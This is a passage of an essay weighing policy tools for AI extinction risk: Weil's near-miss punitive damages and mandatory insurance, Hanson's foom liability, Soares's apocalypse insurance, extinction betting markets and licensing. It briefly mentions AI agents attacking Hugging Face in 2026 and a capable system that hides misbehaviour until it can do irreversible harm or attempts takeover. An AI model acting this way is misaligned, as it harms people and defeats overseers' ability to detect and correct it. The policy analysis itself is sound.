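| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion |
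| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion |

Anthropic could have paid the $80 billion award from the cash and short-term investments it held in mid-2026. At a risk of 1 in 40,000, the award would equal the company's reported value of $2 trillion. A higher risk would cost the company nothing extra, because it could not pay more than it was worth. In September 2026 a colleague of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That estimate covers AI in general, but if one system accounted for a hundredth of that risk, the award would be $80 trillion, forty times Anthropic's value.

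Near-miss damages can therefore leave a developer judgment-proof, just as ordinary damages can. This also weakens Weil's reply to people who doubt that juries can calculate such sums. He told AXRP that random errors don't matter much, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. But suppose the correct award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $8 billion or $152 billion. The average award is right, but a company worth $100 billion would pay either $8 billion or $100 billion, an average of only $54 billion.

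Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan called shared residual liability, in which other frontier developers would help pay when one fails catastrophically, much as American reactor owners do. If five companies of Anthropic's size shared near-miss damages as well, they could pay for an extinction risk of up to 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 40,000, still far short of 1 in 1,000.

### Insurance as a brake

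Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, or if investors put up enough money for it to self-insure. Deployment would then depend partly on someone who may be more cautious than an optimistic founder. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer has little reason to worry about harm its customer would never be liable for.

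Weil understood in 2024 that insurance policies were limited to about $10 billion, although his paper assumes a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low figure and let developers show that they can buy more insurance. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would deal with harm up to that amount, and only larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

A $10 billion policy would cover the near-miss damages for an extinction risk of 1 in 8 million. For a riskier system, the developer would also have to put up its own money, and above some level of risk the insurance requirement would amount to a ban. Weil accepts this, and would like a developer to wait for better safety methods if it thinks its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction.

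An insurer would lose money only if a warning accident happened and led to a lawsuit. It would pay nothing after extinction, so an insurer that expected no warning could sell the policy cheaply however dangerous the system was. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* presents compulsory insurance partly as a safeguard against developers who expect few warnings, but it would be a weak safeguard if their insurers expected few warnings too.

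Some states, including New York and California, generally don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a law setting up the scheme would have to make an exception.

### What the law would have to change

Victims of an AI accident usually have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented their injury. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which a company is liable even if it was careful. He considers this a modest extension of existing law but doesn't expect courts to make it by default.

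Punitive damages would need a much bigger change. Courts require malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that most victims of AI could prove either. The Constitution also limits the size of awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would be valid, and the award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the compensatory damages. In 2007 the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and most of the people harmed by extinction would be outside it.

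An older ruling supports Weil's argument. In 1993 the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. Weil also thinks a statute warning developers in advance might satisfy the court's concern about fairness.

Another rule, in almost every state, bars suits for what a dead person's life was worth to that person, and relatives can sue only for what they lost themselves. Taken literally, the rule would absurdly set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to lose anything. Weil doesn't expect judges to apply it that literally, but he wants legislatures to fix it.

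Weil admits that when legislatures change liability law, they nearly always make suing harder. He hopes liability will look moderate if lawmakers start to consider banning large models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Weil was still presenting the full framework in February 2026, at Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

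### Estimating a disaster that didn't happen

To estimate N, Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, testers would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being able to help someone release a pandemic virus and, if able, a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so. If the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, this adds $100 million to N. The total is a lower bound, since testers will miss some possibilities.

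A lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might be the kind of case Weil has in mind. One expert could testify that deploying the agents had carried a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, which would put punitive damages at $80 million. Another could say one in a million, which would raise them to $80 billion. The jury would have no comparable past events to help it choose between the two estimates.

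The economist Robin Hanson has proposed giving juries less discretion. His "foom liability" uses a checklist of features that an AI would probably need to kill everyone, and the damages grow exponentially with the number of features present. If each feature multiplied the award by four, five features would multiply it by 1,024. This is more predictable than Weil's formula, but Weil objects that the numbers are arbitrary and that many of the features, such as self-improvement, aren't simply present or absent.

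Weil also replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. Unlike a regulator writing rules in advance, a jury knows how the system failed. This is an advantage, but Weil overstates it when he says that liability always requires less knowledge than regulation. Suppose an office refuses licences to systems with an extinction risk above one in a million. Two experts who put a system's risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would agree that the office should refuse it a licence, although their estimates of the damages would differ by $72 trillion.

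### If no warning comes first

Weil concedes two problems with near-miss damages. Developers would pay them only after a near miss, but a capable system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm, and its developer would have paid nothing by then. Developers would also have a strong reason to eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits, even if this did little to prevent large ones. The elasticities in the formula help with this second problem only while there are still some plaintiffs.

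He replies that developers don't need to see many accidents, as long as they expect a good chance of one before a catastrophe. A system might try to take over too early and fail, or put a short-term goal ahead of avoiding detection. The intrusions of 2026 give his argument some support, because AI agents from two leading developers did visible but limited damage. But the intrusions are weak evidence about future systems that may be better at hiding what they do.

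Liability would not cover some dangers, even with warnings. In Weil's example, a company releases an open model, Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases something harmful. No court would hold the first company liable. Liability would also do little to restrain AI projects run by governments.

### Apocalypse insurance

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes making developers pay before anything goes wrong. He calls the payments insurance, but they would go to every person whose life the developer put at risk, in exchange for permission to take that risk. An ordinary insurer, by contrast, would charge very little for cover against destroying the world, since it would never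 have to pay a claim.

If the risk of extinction is one in a million and each life is valued at $10 million, each person would receive $10. The total is $80 billion, the same as in Weil's scheme, but payment doesn't depend on a warning accident or a lawsuit. This proposal is in effect a Pigouvian tax on extinction risk, with the revenue divided among everyone on Earth.

A commenter on the post estimated how much AI developers would owe each year. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had put the risk of an AI apocalypse by 2100 at 0.38 percent. If the world is worth 20 times its yearly output, and developers pay in 77 equal yearly instalments, together they would owe about $100 billion a year. The commenter noted that this leaves out the value of human life, and that at $10 million per person the bill would be about $3.9 trillion a year.

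Others objected that the scheme has no way to find the right price. There are no data for calculating the probability, and an official who could choose it could set it high to punish any activity the government disliked. The $10 million figure also doesn't hold for large risks. Someone who would take $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death might refuse $1 million for a 10 percent chance. If the developer needed everybody's consent, one such person could stop it.

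Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI might create, which opens a large loophole. A developer that expected to control a tenth of the universe could promise humanity another one percent of it and carry on as before without paying anything now.

Soares replied that he hadn't meant to offer a finished policy. He was arguing that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for them is a form of theft, even by libertarian standards. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme, and instead advocates an international halt to AI development, enforced by governments.

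### Betting on extinction

A betting market on extinction could not set the premiums, because a winning bet would never pay out. The price of such a bet would be close to zero whatever the risk.

Traders could get around this by paying the pessimist first. Suppose an optimist pays $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay it with interest in ten years if the world still exists. At an interest rate of 4 percent and no risk of extinction, a fair repayment is $148. A pessimist who put the risk at 10 percent would promise up to $164, because the debt would disappear in one case out of ten. The agreed repayment would therefore give some indication of the risk. But a risk of one in a million would raise the repayment by less than a fiftieth of a cent, and ordinary doubts about whether the pessimist would repay would affect it far more. The market would also measure extinction risk from every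 source, whereas a premium has to reflect the risk from one developer.

Governments could auction the right to train, say, three large models a year. The winners would be the developers that expected the most profit, perhaps because they underestimated the danger. Or a government could create 11 votes on each training run and make the developer buy six. This might stop projects that most voters thought reckless. But unlike a market, it wouldn't reward accurate forecasts by moving money from voters who judged badly to those who judged well.

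That leaves bets on questions that will be settled soon, such as whether a particular lawsuit against a developer will succeed. These could help insurers price warning accidents, but somebody would still have to guess how often a warning accident would turn into an extinction.

### The case for licensing first

The Common Dreams opinion piece, published in October 2026, opposes Anthropic's share offering on the ground that irreparable harm can be dealt with only by regulation in advance: licences, independent tests before deployment and a legal power to stop dangerous work. Shareholders can lose no more than they invest. The piece considers this privilege justified only if insurance, regulation or compensation covers the harm a company does to others, and nothing could cover extinction.

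The piece proposes that Congress require a federal licence before any frontier developer sells shares to the public. The licence would include a power to pause training or deployment, and no contract could override that power. This matters because Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, so it could still owe about $414 billion if it paused. Once pension funds held the shares, many investors would also oppose a pause.

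The argument works against any scheme that collects money only after a catastrophe. It works less well against Soares's proposal, which would charge developers beforehand, or Weil's, which would charge them after a smaller accident. The piece also calls for insurance and compensation funds, which is sensible because most accidents leave survivors who can be compensated. It would make directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they overrode safety findings. Prosecutors could enforce this rule before a disaster and without estimating its probability.

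Weil objects that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so regulators can't write rules that would ensure their safety. Rules can make companies adopt known precautions but give them little reason to look for new ones. He also distrusts yes-or-no decisions by officials, and would rather have a licensing office decide how much insurance a developer needs.

He is fairly persuasive about small risks, where developers can afford the charge and can lower it by being careful. But at a risk of 1 in 1,000, nobody could pay $80 trillion, so a requirement to insure that sum would stop the system just as a refused licence would. The two approaches would still differ in who decides. A licensing office can refuse because it fears extinction, while an insurer loses money only on lawsuits. The Common Dreams piece acknowledges that a government could use licences to extract favours, such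 as unrestricted military access to models.

### Who would get the money

Under Weil's plan, plaintiffs would receive the money unless a law said otherwise. A patient in the drug trial would receive $20 million for $100,000 of harm. Weil has suggested that some of the money might go elsewhere, and there are precedents. Indiana, for example, takes 75 percent of punitive awards for a fund that compensates victims of violent crime. A similar law for AI could send $1.5 billion of the drug-trial award to safety research, though a laboratory couldn't plan around money that arrived only after accidents. Weil would instead pay for safety research through prizes, subsidies and direct government investment.

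Soares's payments would go to everyone on Earth, and safety researchers would get the same $10 as anyone else. In a market for extinction risk, the money would pass between traders. The licensing plan in Common Dreams includes compensation funds for victims, but doesn't set aside money for research.

Shared residual liability might encourage some research without funding it. Oxford Law Blogs suggests that developers might agree to build more alignment tools and share them, because each would owe less if its rivals caused fewer disasters.
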